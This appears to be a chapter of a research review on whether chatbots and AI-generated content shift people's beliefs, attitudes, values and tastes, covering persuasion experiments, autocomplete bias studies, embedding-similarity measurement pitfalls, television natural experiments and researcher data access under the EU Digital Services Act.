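A person's values could change even if her abilities don't, just as she can lose the ability to write a song and still care about all the same things. A change in values might matter more than a lost ability, because values affect how people vote and treat one another as well as what they listen to. But it is harder to detect, because survey answers can also change for other reasons.

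### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true. An attitude is how much they favour or oppose one particular thing, such as a law. A value is broader and affects their attitudes to many things.

Suppose a survey asks Ruth whether the law should let people sell a kidney. She cares about saving lives and about protecting poor people from exploitation. A simple model of her attitude multiplies the importance of each value by how much she expects the law to help or harm it:

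attitude = sum of (importance of the value × expected effect of the law on it)

A person might judge a law by multiplying the importance she gives each value by the effect she expects the law to have on it, then adding the results. If she gives saving lives an importance of 5 and expects a modest benefit of +0.4, and gives preventing exploitation an importance of 4 and expects serious harm of −0.8, her total is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so she opposes the law. If a chatbot then convinces her that the law would save twice as many lives as she thought, the total becomes 4 − 3.2 = +0.8, and she supports it. The chatbot has changed her position by changing her belief about the law's effects, without changing her values.

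She would also have switched sides if the chatbot had made her care half as much about exploitation, since 2 − 1.6 = +0.4. We can't tell these two cases apart by asking her about kidneys, but we might by asking her about sweatshops. If she cares less about exploitation in general, she should mind sweatshops less too, even though the chatbot never mentioned them.

An experimenter can test for a changed belief or attitude in much the same way as for a changed taste. When asked about their attitudes, participants may give the answers they think the experimenter wants (demand effects), so it helps if the follow-up looks like an unrelated survey. To show that a value has changed, an experiment would have to cover issues the chatbot never mentioned, and ideally include choices that require Ruth to give something up, such as paying more for clothes from safer factories. Very few experiments on AI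 do this.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

People can pick up a bias from an AI even if nobody intended to teach it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

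The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time, probably because people's answers were often wrong, which left the network with few reliable clues for predicting them. If 53% of coin tosses land heads, always guessing heads is right 53% of the time, while guessing heads 53% of the time is right only about 50% of the time. A network that exaggerates the bias therefore makes better predictions. When the researchers trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

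Next, 50 new people judged faces alongside the biased network. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned to judge faces more as the network did rather than copying its answers.

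Other groups did the same task with answers from people instead of the network, or with a false label on the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
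| People | Another person | 11% | No clear change | No clear change |

People deferred to answers labelled as AI about twice as often or more as to answers labelled as human, whether a person or an AI had actually given them. But their own judgement shifted most when the answers came from an AI and were labelled that way. An AI's bias may be easier to learn because its answers are more consistent than people's.

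Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, although their experiment completed only one cycle. They didn't train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so we can't tell whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

Accurate AI also improved people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm gave the correct answer and another overestimated by about 25 points. After practising with the accurate one, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

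### Pictures of bankers and physicists

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, which is closer to people's values than judging whether a face looks sad. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the AI images, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

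The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1 to 13. Participants judged who was *likely* to be a financial manager, not who ought to be one, so their answers show what they believed about the world. Someone could come to believe that most financial managers are White men and be angrier about it than before. The control group saw no pictures of people, so real photographs with the same imbalance might have had the same effect.

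A larger project got a different result with a less direct measure. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 1,881 people across three studies used a simulated image generator that produced pictures of people in jobs such as physicist. In two of the studies, participants then took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to estimate how strongly they connected brilliance with gender. Stereotyped pictures didn't increase the bias compared with pictures of neutral objects such as DVDs, but pictures that reversed the stereotype reduced it.

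The participants who saw only objects already showed a fairly strong bias, so a few more pictures of male physicists may have added little to it. Pictures of female physicists were more surprising. But fewer than 5% of people preferred the pictures that reversed the stereotype, and most wanted ones that were balanced or matched reality. So a generator tuned on people's preferences probably won't produce the pictures that reduced bias.

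It also matters whether a bias remains after people stop using the AI. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI-written character descriptions strengthened or reversed gender stereotypes in people's choices, depending on the descriptions' slant, but people could see the AI's advice while choosing. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a stricter test, in which people classified simulated medical images with a biased AI's help and continued to make its mistakes when they later worked without it.

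### Slant in summaries

A chatbot can also influence people's opinions when they only want information. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

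| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant requested | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant requested | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The 0.1 gap between Wikipedia and the ordinary GPT-4o summary is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step in the liberal direction. The researchers attribute it to a slant the model acquired in training. In further tests, GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events in a liberal way. We can't tell from the opinion scores alone which text was slanted, since they would be the same if GPT-4o were neutral and Wikipedia leaned conservative.

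Summaries with a liberal slant moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, but those with a conservative slant had a clear effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may write less convincingly when it argues against its own leanings.

The team chose events that few people know about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. He also said that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but that nobody has tested this yet. The effects might also cancel out if people use several chatbots with different leanings or hear the other side from friends.

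### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing down an opinion takes more commitment than reading a summary. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

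People who wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for that side in any given sentence. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant most. But those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also argued for that side more often, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

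In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Demand effects probably don't explain much of this, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. A more serious weakness is that the researchers asked people only at the end what they had thought before, and the assistant seems to have affected those memories as well.

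Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since fixed this problem. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which the attitudes of those who wrote with an AI assistant's slanted suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment covered four topics and recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. The attitudes of people who wrote without the suggestions didn't shift.

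One theory of how AI suggestions change attitudes is that people infer their opinions partly from what they do, so someone who has just written that the death penalty is wrong may conclude that she opposes it. But Scientific American reports that, in this research, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so accepting the AI's words can't be the whole explanation. Exposure to new arguments can't fully explain the shift either, because a plain list of the same arguments had a smaller effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Suggestions may have more influence when people see them while still deciding what to say. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

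All of these studies measured attitudes to particular issues. None tested whether an assistant that opposed the death penalty also made people more forgiving in general.

### Persuasion that uses the values people already have

Chatbots that try to persuade people often appeal to their existing values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one was neutral and the other two framed the facts in terms of particular values to argue for higher or lower spending. On average, people who talked to one of those two moved in the direction it favoured.

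Many people resisted when the framing clashed with their politics. About a third of conservatives hardened their position after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did over half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases. The study was small and exploratory, and 178 people didn't complete it. Still, this is what we would expect if the chatbots changed how people connected defence spending to their values, but not the values themselves. In Ruth's case, a chatbot could try to persuade her to support kidney sales by pointing out that poor people also die waiting for kidneys, without making her care less about exploitation.

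### Does the change last?

Three experiments on persuasive chatbots followed up with participants, and their results seem to conflict on whether the effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that grew over two weeks. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) found that effects on support for transgender rights faded within a week. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports that people were still more favourable to legal kidney markets after 18 weeks.

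| | Teng and colleagues | Crabtree and colleagues | Sheen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Minor moral wrongs | Transgender rights | Kidney markets |
| People at the start | 53 | 2,877 | 632 |
| People at the last follow-up | 47 | 1,155 | 350 |
| Last follow-up | 2 weeks | 1 week | 18 weeks |
| What the comparison involved | Chats about neutral topics | No conversation | Writing a paragraph on the topic |

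Teng and colleagues asked people in Hong Kong, mostly students, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

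High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the persuasive chats and were 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who also had low ratings, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. But the changes over those two weeks were small enough to be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the effect grew.

Its design also makes the lasting effect hard to measure. Suppose a student's real opinion of the teacher is a 5, but her answers vary between 3 and 7 with her mood. If she says 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she says 3, it argues for strictness. Either way, her answer two weeks later will probably be closer to 5 because of regression to the mean, and the chatbot will seem to have persuaded her.

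The researchers looked for this in the acts that people hadn't discussed. Five minutes later, the ratings of those acts hadn't changed, perhaps because people remembered their earlier answers. After two weeks, the undiscussed acts first rated above 5 had also fallen, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the gap between the two sets of ratings was narrowing, the chatbot's effect was shrinking.

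The immediate change might have come from careful thought rather than from the chatbot's arguments. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and five minutes of thinking carefully about any act might move them the same way. A chatbot that discussed the act without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

The study's title refers to moral values, but participants rated only eight specific acts. They also rated how severely each person deserved to be punished, and the chatbot had no clear overall effect on those ratings two weeks later. The researchers reply that they had instructed the chatbot to change judgements of immorality, not punishment. That explanation is fair, but it suggests that the chatbot changed participants' answers to one question rather than their underlying values.

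### A large trial and a long one

Crabtree and colleagues ran a much larger trial. GPT-4o talked with each person in the treatment group for about six exchanges. It was meant to argue for transgender rights by appealing to the moral concerns the person had ranked highly in a questionnaire, but in roughly nine out of ten conversations it fell back on fairness, whatever the person cared about most. The table shows the effects estimated with the researchers' most careful statistical model.

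| Measure | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with statements supporting transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |

After a week, the estimated effect on people's willingness to act had almost disappeared, but the estimated effect on their agreement with the statements had hardly changed. None of the effects was clearly different from zero in this model, partly because more than half of the participants had left and the estimates had become less precise. For agreement, this means we can no longer be sure there is an effect, not that the effect faded.

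Demand effects could explain some of the initial gain. A person who has just told a friendly chatbot that she might contact her representative may feel awkward saying a minute later that she won't. The control group had no conversation, so they felt no such pressure. Also, 12% of the treatment group dropped out before the first survey ended, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left disliked the topic, the remaining treatment group would have looked more supportive whatever the chatbot said.

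The researchers measured people's moral concerns only before the conversation, so we don't know whether the chatbot changed them. We have little reason to expect that it did, because the method was designed to work with the concerns people already had.

Sheen's participants had a shorter conversation, with three chances to reply to GPT-3.5. Eighteen weeks later, their average support for kidney markets had risen from 3.95 at the start to 4.27 on a nine-point scale, while the control group's had gone from 3.61 to 3.57. Only the first change was statistically significant, which is the basis for the thesis's claim of a lasting effect.

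However, the right test is whether the two groups changed by different amounts. They clearly did after one week, but after seven and eighteen weeks the difference was small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.13). Only about 85 people remained in the control group by then, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Participants had probably given kidney markets little thought before, which may have made their attitudes easier to change.

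The three studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, since all are consistent with a small change in attitude that might last for weeks, and none provides good evidence that the change grows. The best evidence of a lasting change is still the earlier experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. But that experiment changed beliefs, which may be easier to change permanently than attitudes because people can't easily go back to relying on evidence they have learned is wrong.

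### Asking a chatbot what to do

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the topic, whereas in everyday life people bring their own problems. Most of the young people in the Gallup survey had asked AI for advice, but that doesn't show how many let it decide for them.

Suppose Ruth's father has fallen twice at home, and she asks a chatbot whether to move him into care against his wishes. The answer depends on how much his safety matters compared with his independence. If she doesn't say how she weighs them, the chatbot has to assume a weighting. She may follow its advice without changing her values, but her decision will then reflect the chatbot's weighting instead of her own. If a million people ask the same chatbot, families that would have made different choices may start to make similar ones.

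Ruth's values might change later. If people do infer their values from their actions, she may come to think of herself as someone who puts safety first. But advice can also make a person's values clearer to them. If the chatbot recommends the care home and she immediately feels that this is wrong, she has learned how much her father's independence matters to her. A sycophantic chatbot would give her less chance to find out, because it would guess what she wanted to hear and recommend that.

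Records of conversations can show how often people ask chatbots about their dilemmas, but not what they would have done otherwise. To measure the effect of handing over decisions, researchers could randomly assign some people to consult a chatbot about their dilemmas for several months and others to work them out alone or with friends. Everyone would then face new dilemmas without help. If the chatbot group's answers were closer to the chatbot's than the other group's were, even on subjects they had never discussed with it, that would be fairly good evidence of a change in values.

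### Children and teenagers

If generated content does change values, young people seem most likely to be affected. Glickman and Sharot suggest that children may adopt an AI's biases more readily because their knowledge is more flexible, but they didn't test any children. The main persuasion experiments also used adults. The youngest group, in Hong Kong, had an average age of 23.

The history study gives an indirect reason for concern about children. Its summaries probably influenced readers because they had no firm opinions about the events, and a twelve-year-old has no firm opinions about most of history. She might well first learn about a war or a strike from a chatbot, whereas an adult has usually heard several accounts already. But children also learn what matters from parents, friends and teachers, whom they see every day and whose approval they want. A slight slant in a homework summary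 may have little influence by comparison.

Experiments on whether generated content changes young people's values would be difficult to justify, since few parents would let researchers slant their child's chatbot for a year. Researchers could instead follow teenagers who use AI to different degrees, but those who ask it for moral advice may already differ from those who ask their parents. Teenagers' values also change a great deal without AI, so such a study would need a comparison group that rarely uses it. So many young people already use AI that this group may soon be hard to find.

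## Why are long-run cultural effects so hard to measure?

Teenagers who rarely use AI are hard to find, but even with plenty of them to study, researchers would still struggle to determine how ten years of AI-generated content affects a person. The first problem is with the records that platforms keep.

### What a listening history leaves out

A streaming service records what a listener plays, but it also chooses what to offer her. If it never offers her folk music, its records contain no information about whether she would like it, and no statistical method can supply it afterwards.

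The service could learn more by filling a few places in everyone's list at random. If listeners like Ruth play one in five of the random AI-made piano tracks one year and one in three the next, the number of tracks on offer can't explain the rise. But random tracks usually suit listeners less well than chosen ones, so people would skip more songs.

### Slow changes and short tests

Platforms usually test a change for a few weeks, which in Knight's model is too short for anyone to come to like an unfamiliar style. A short test also needs far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a simple experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group. Suppose a new feed shifts people's taste by d = 0.1 over a year, at a steady rate. A year-long experiment would need 1,600 people per group. After two weeks, the effect would be only one twenty-sixth as large, so a two-week experiment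 would need 26² times as many people, or about 1.1 million per group.

A large platform can't easily get two million of its users to rate the same songs, so it counts clicks instead. If people's tastes only start to change in the third month, a two-week test will miss the change however many people take part. But people drop out of longer experiments. Sheen's study of attitudes to kidney markets lost almost half its participants in 18 weeks.

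### Everyone lives in the same culture

Suppose a music service keeps AI songs out of Ruth's recommendations for three years and compares her with users who get them. AI songs still influence her, because her bandmate plays them in the van and some of the songwriters she follows have started to copy them. The algorithm that picks human-made songs for her also learns from people who hear AI songs.

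If AI music makes the average listener 10 points fonder of slow synthetic choruses, 4 through her own listening and 6 through friends and imitators, an experiment that compares people who hear AI music with people who don't would detect only the 4 points. The other 6, which statisticians call a spillover, also reach the comparison group. The more AI music changes the whole culture, the smaller the share of the change such an experiment can detect.

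### Moving targets

The chatbot people use at the end of a three-year study may be very different from the one they used at the start, even if the name is the same. An average over the three years might then not describe any model they actually used. Measures also go out of date. For example, some words associated with AI writing have already become less common in some conference papers. A researcher who tracked only those words would conclude that AI's influence was shrinking, even if more people were using it every year.

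Guilbeault and colleagues suspect a deeper problem. They argue that as AI models get better at describing a culture, they get worse at predicting where it will go, because the same models are now part of that culture as chatbots. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison is only an analogy, but it is a fair warning about forecasts, because a model trained only on text from before 2022 has learned how culture changed when hardly anyone talked to such models.

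Researchers often don't know which works are AI-made either. Suppose heavy and light listeners to AI music differ by an average of 10 points, and a study with equal numbers of each misclassifies 20% of both groups. The study would measure a difference of only 6 points, because each group would include some people who belong in the other. Asking people what they listen to could make the error worse, because they tend to assume that their favourites are human-made and so would leave out the AI tracks they like most.

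### A similarity score that measured length

Even with years of data, a researcher can go wrong by trusting the measuring tool. Many studies of homogenisation use mean pairwise cosine similarity. The list of numbers that makes up an embedding can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a group of texts, the score is

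H = (sum of the cosines of all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Three comments make three pairs. If their cosines are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the group scores 0.6.

Fengming Liu used this score in an earlier study of two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, conservatives' comments on their own forum scored 0.0081 higher for similarity than their earlier trend predicted, while the score for liberals' comments on theirs changed far less. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined the same 6.06 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that the score had mostly measured comment length.

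They first took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The authors and topics stayed the same, but the score rose by 0.064, from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, which is eight times the effect Liu had reported. The embeddings came from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts. It represents a comment by averaging over its words, so the oddities of single words probably cancel out in longer comments, making their averages more alike.

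Next, they ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either forum. This kept the pattern of lengths but removed everything else, including who wrote the comments and what they were about. In the real comments, the conservatives' score shifted by 0.0089 more than the liberals'. In the placebo, the gap averaged 0.0072, or 81% of the supposed difference.

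The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. The score also fell and then levelled off. But the statistical analysis had extended the early decline in a straight line, so the levelling off looked like a sudden rise. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, they found no clear difference between the two groups with any of three embedding models.

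Longer texts can lead to the same mistake. On two technical sites run by Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, the score jumped after ChatGPT's release, which looked like homogenisation. But answers had also become slightly longer, and a placebo based on length alone produced an even bigger jump.

The corrected measure did show one large change. On both forums, conservatives' and liberals' comments became much more alike between 2019 and 2022, and stopped converging before ChatGPT came out. Liu and Shu chose this measure after seeing what was wrong with the old one, and they don't know why the comments converged. But a study that started in 2022 would have missed the change.

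### When the usual correction backfires

Embeddings from some models all point in roughly the same direction. Pairs of random Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, compared with 0.111 with a model trained to compare sentences. The usual correction is to subtract the average embedding from each one and rescale the results to the same length, but this can make a real effect appear reversed.

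On a map with the average story at its centre, two AI-assisted stories might lie 1 km north and 1 km south of the centre, 2 km apart, while two unaided stories lie 10 km east and 10 km north-east, nearly 8 km apart. Cosine similarity ignores these distances and compares only the stories' directions from the centre. The AI-assisted stories are in opposite directions and score −1, while the unaided ones are 45 degrees apart and score 0.71, so the pair that is farther apart gets the higher similarity score.

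Liu and Shu found this in real data when they reanalysed the short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than unaided ones before the correction, but appeared less alike after it, with all three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average story, so the correction's stretching exaggerated the small differences between them. Measuring each story's distance from the centre of its own group, without any stretching, recovered the original effect.

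Liu and Shu therefore recommend using distances of this kind, calculated among texts of similar length. They also recommend using embedding models built for comparing sentences and reporting how similar two random texts look. Researchers should report the length placebo next to the main result, which takes little extra work because the embeddings already exist. They should then repeat the analysis with several models and starting dates, and test it on artificial data that contain no real change. When Liu and Shu ran the standard test on such data, it found a "significant" change in 10–15% of runs, rather than the expected 5%.

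The protocol also separates shared topics from shared style, because similarity caused by news events can easily be mistaken for the influence of AI. Comments became more alike in the weeks of major political events because people were discussing the same news. On r/AskALiberal, the largest jump came in the week of 7 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Liu and Shu also rated 31 studies for their exposure to these problems. They rated six of the 12 studies that compared different periods as at risk, but none of the 14 that used more suitable embedding models to compare groups at one time. These ratings don't show that any particular result is wrong. Still, the evidence from randomised experiments that AI made stories more alike looks more reliable than claims that a whole website has become more uniform since 2022.

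### What television did over decades

Economists have measured cultural effects over decades by studying how television spread. It reached some places years before others, often for reasons unrelated to the people living there.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the early 1980s. It showed soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows, with no news until 1991. By 1985 it reached about half of the population, and by the end of 1990 almost everyone. A hill could block the signal to one town but not to a neighbouring town equally far from the transmitter, so the researchers could compare similar towns that differed in reception.

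In the 2017 version of the paper, Durante and colleagues estimate that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by 0.85 percentage points in 1994, when he first ran for office. The effect lasted for five elections. It came entirely from people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the groups that watched the most television. Adults who had received the stronger signal before the age of 10 also scored lower on tests in 2012, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of a standard deviation in literacy.

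The voting result is more secure than the one on skills, because only 4,598 adults of all ages took the skills tests and fairly few of them had been young children in 1985. It also isn't clear that anyone's political values changed. According to the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), surveys didn't show Mediaset viewers becoming more conservative. These viewers were less engaged in civic life and preferred politicians who spoke simply. In 2013, the towns that had received Mediaset early gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a populist party with quite different policies.

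*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) tracked the spread of Globo, the network that made most of Brazil's soap operas. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one, while real Brazilian families were much larger. Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, according to passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). That is about the same effect as 1.6 extra years of schooling, and it accounts for about 7% of the country's fall in fertility.

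Fertility was already falling across Brazil, so Globo might have arrived first in the places where it was falling fastest. But in the 2008 version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues found no drop in an area's fertility before Globo arrived, and no clear effect from a rival network that showed imported programmes. Parents also took names from the soaps. The 20 most popular baby names in an area included a current main character's name 33% of the time where people could watch Globo, and 8.5% of the time where they couldn't. This suggests that the stories themselves mattered, though we can't tell from births whether women's values had changed or they had just learned that a small family was possible.

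Television did not harm American children's test scores in the same way. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) used a four-year freeze on new broadcasting licences that began in 1948. In cities that got television before the freeze, pupils of all ages in 1965 had grown up with it. In cities that had to wait, the younger pupils had television as small children but the oldest did not.

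Suppose younger and older pupils in an early city both average 50 on an age-adjusted scale, while in a late city the younger pupils average 48 and the older ones 47. The late city has lower scores overall, perhaps because it is poorer, but that affects both age groups. Its younger pupils score 1 point higher than its older ones, while the early city has no such gap, so the estimated effect of television is a gain of 1 point.

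Using data on over 300,000 pupils, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that each year of television before school raised later test scores by 0.02 standard deviations. They could rule out a reduction of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. In the 2007 version, they explain that the effect depends on what television replaces. It was most positive for children whose parents spent little time reading to them, and may have been negative for some children with highly educated parents.

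The Italian and American results are compatible, since the programmes, the children's ages and what the children would otherwise have been doing all differed. A chatbot that replaces an hour of reading may likewise have a different effect from one that helps a child whose parents can't. All three studies also relied on records of votes, births or test scores kept for other purposes, and nobody keeps comparable records of taste.

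### Eight versions of one music market

Television reached thousands of towns, so luck in any one of them hardly mattered, but a culture as a whole has only one history, and chance may play a large part in what becomes popular. To get round this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people online and randomly assigned some of the people to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Another group saw no download counts.

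Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Songs that did very well among people who saw no counts seldom flopped in the eight worlds where people could see them, and the least popular songs seldom became hits, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. The effect was stronger when the website listed songs in order of popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the true popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

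If AI-made folk songs top the charts in 2027, we can't conclude that people's taste moved towards them, because a few early plays might have been enough to put them there. An experiment could test for an effect of AI with eight separate music services, four with AI-made songs and four without, each recommending songs based on its own users' choices. If AI made no difference, the chance that the four AI services would all end up less varied than the other four would be 1 in 70. Eight services could be enough to detect a large effect. A single service would not be enough even with a million users, because a few early plays could still have shaped what they all chose.

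### Designs for generated content

In the simplest long experiment, a platform would withhold AI-made songs from a random 1% of users for several years and have everyone rate the same unlabelled tracks each year. This would measure the direct effect of listening but miss spillovers, such as users influencing their friends' tastes. Withholding the songs from whole towns or schools would capture more of these spillovers, because most of a person's friends would be in the same group, but researchers would need many towns or schools.

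Companies could also release a new generator or feed in different regions at different times, in random order. The delay would have to last years, as it did with television, and few companies would accept that. Regulation sometimes creates such delays by accident. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) explains that Meta has agreed to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, subject to court approval. The British government expects similar protections for its own teenagers. If those come later, researchers could compare the two countries in the meantime.

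Comparing two countries gives weak evidence because so much else differs between them. National bans have the same problem, and a government may impose one because teenagers' habits are already changing. A ban on companion chatbots for everyone born after a certain date would be more useful, because researchers could compare people born just before that date with people born just after. The two groups would be alike in most other ways, but they would be in the same classes at school, so they would still influence each other to some extent.

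Cohort comparisons would be the closest match to the American television study. Researchers could give 15-year-olds the same tests of taste, writing and moral judgement every year, in places where AI spread at different speeds. For example, a good music generator might work in Portuguese two years before Finnish, for reasons unrelated to Finnish teenagers. But researchers have to start testing before the change they want to measure, and it is already late to do that for chatbots.

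### What platforms would have to share

Most of these designs need data that only companies have. Researchers would need to know what the platform showed each person, including skipped items, and which items it had identified as AI-made. They would also need records going back years and the dates when models and ranking algorithms changed. Results from the companies' own experiments would help too, especially from any with long-running holdout groups.

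Researchers' access to social media data has mostly been getting worse. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, according to Boutopoulou, who led a British taskforce's report on the subject. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

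Since October 2025, academics have been able to use the European Union's Digital Services Act to ask national regulators for access to the largest platforms' internal data, but they must meet seven conditions. These are listed in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of these platforms. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team filed on the day the application portal opened. The request failed on five of the seven conditions, partly because the team had not sufficiently justified the data and the time period it wanted. Having to justify the time period could be a serious obstacle for anyone who needs years of records.

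By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data and none had obtained it, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators still hadn't approved any requests in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Some researchers have obtained public data through a separate route, but public posts don't show what each person saw.

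In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It counts as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers could then request data on what ChatGPT tells people, but only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, minors or fundamental rights. A study of whether chatbots affect teenagers' wellbeing would probably qualify, but a study of whether they make everyone's songs sound the same might not.

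## When is a change of taste a harm, and what can be done about it?

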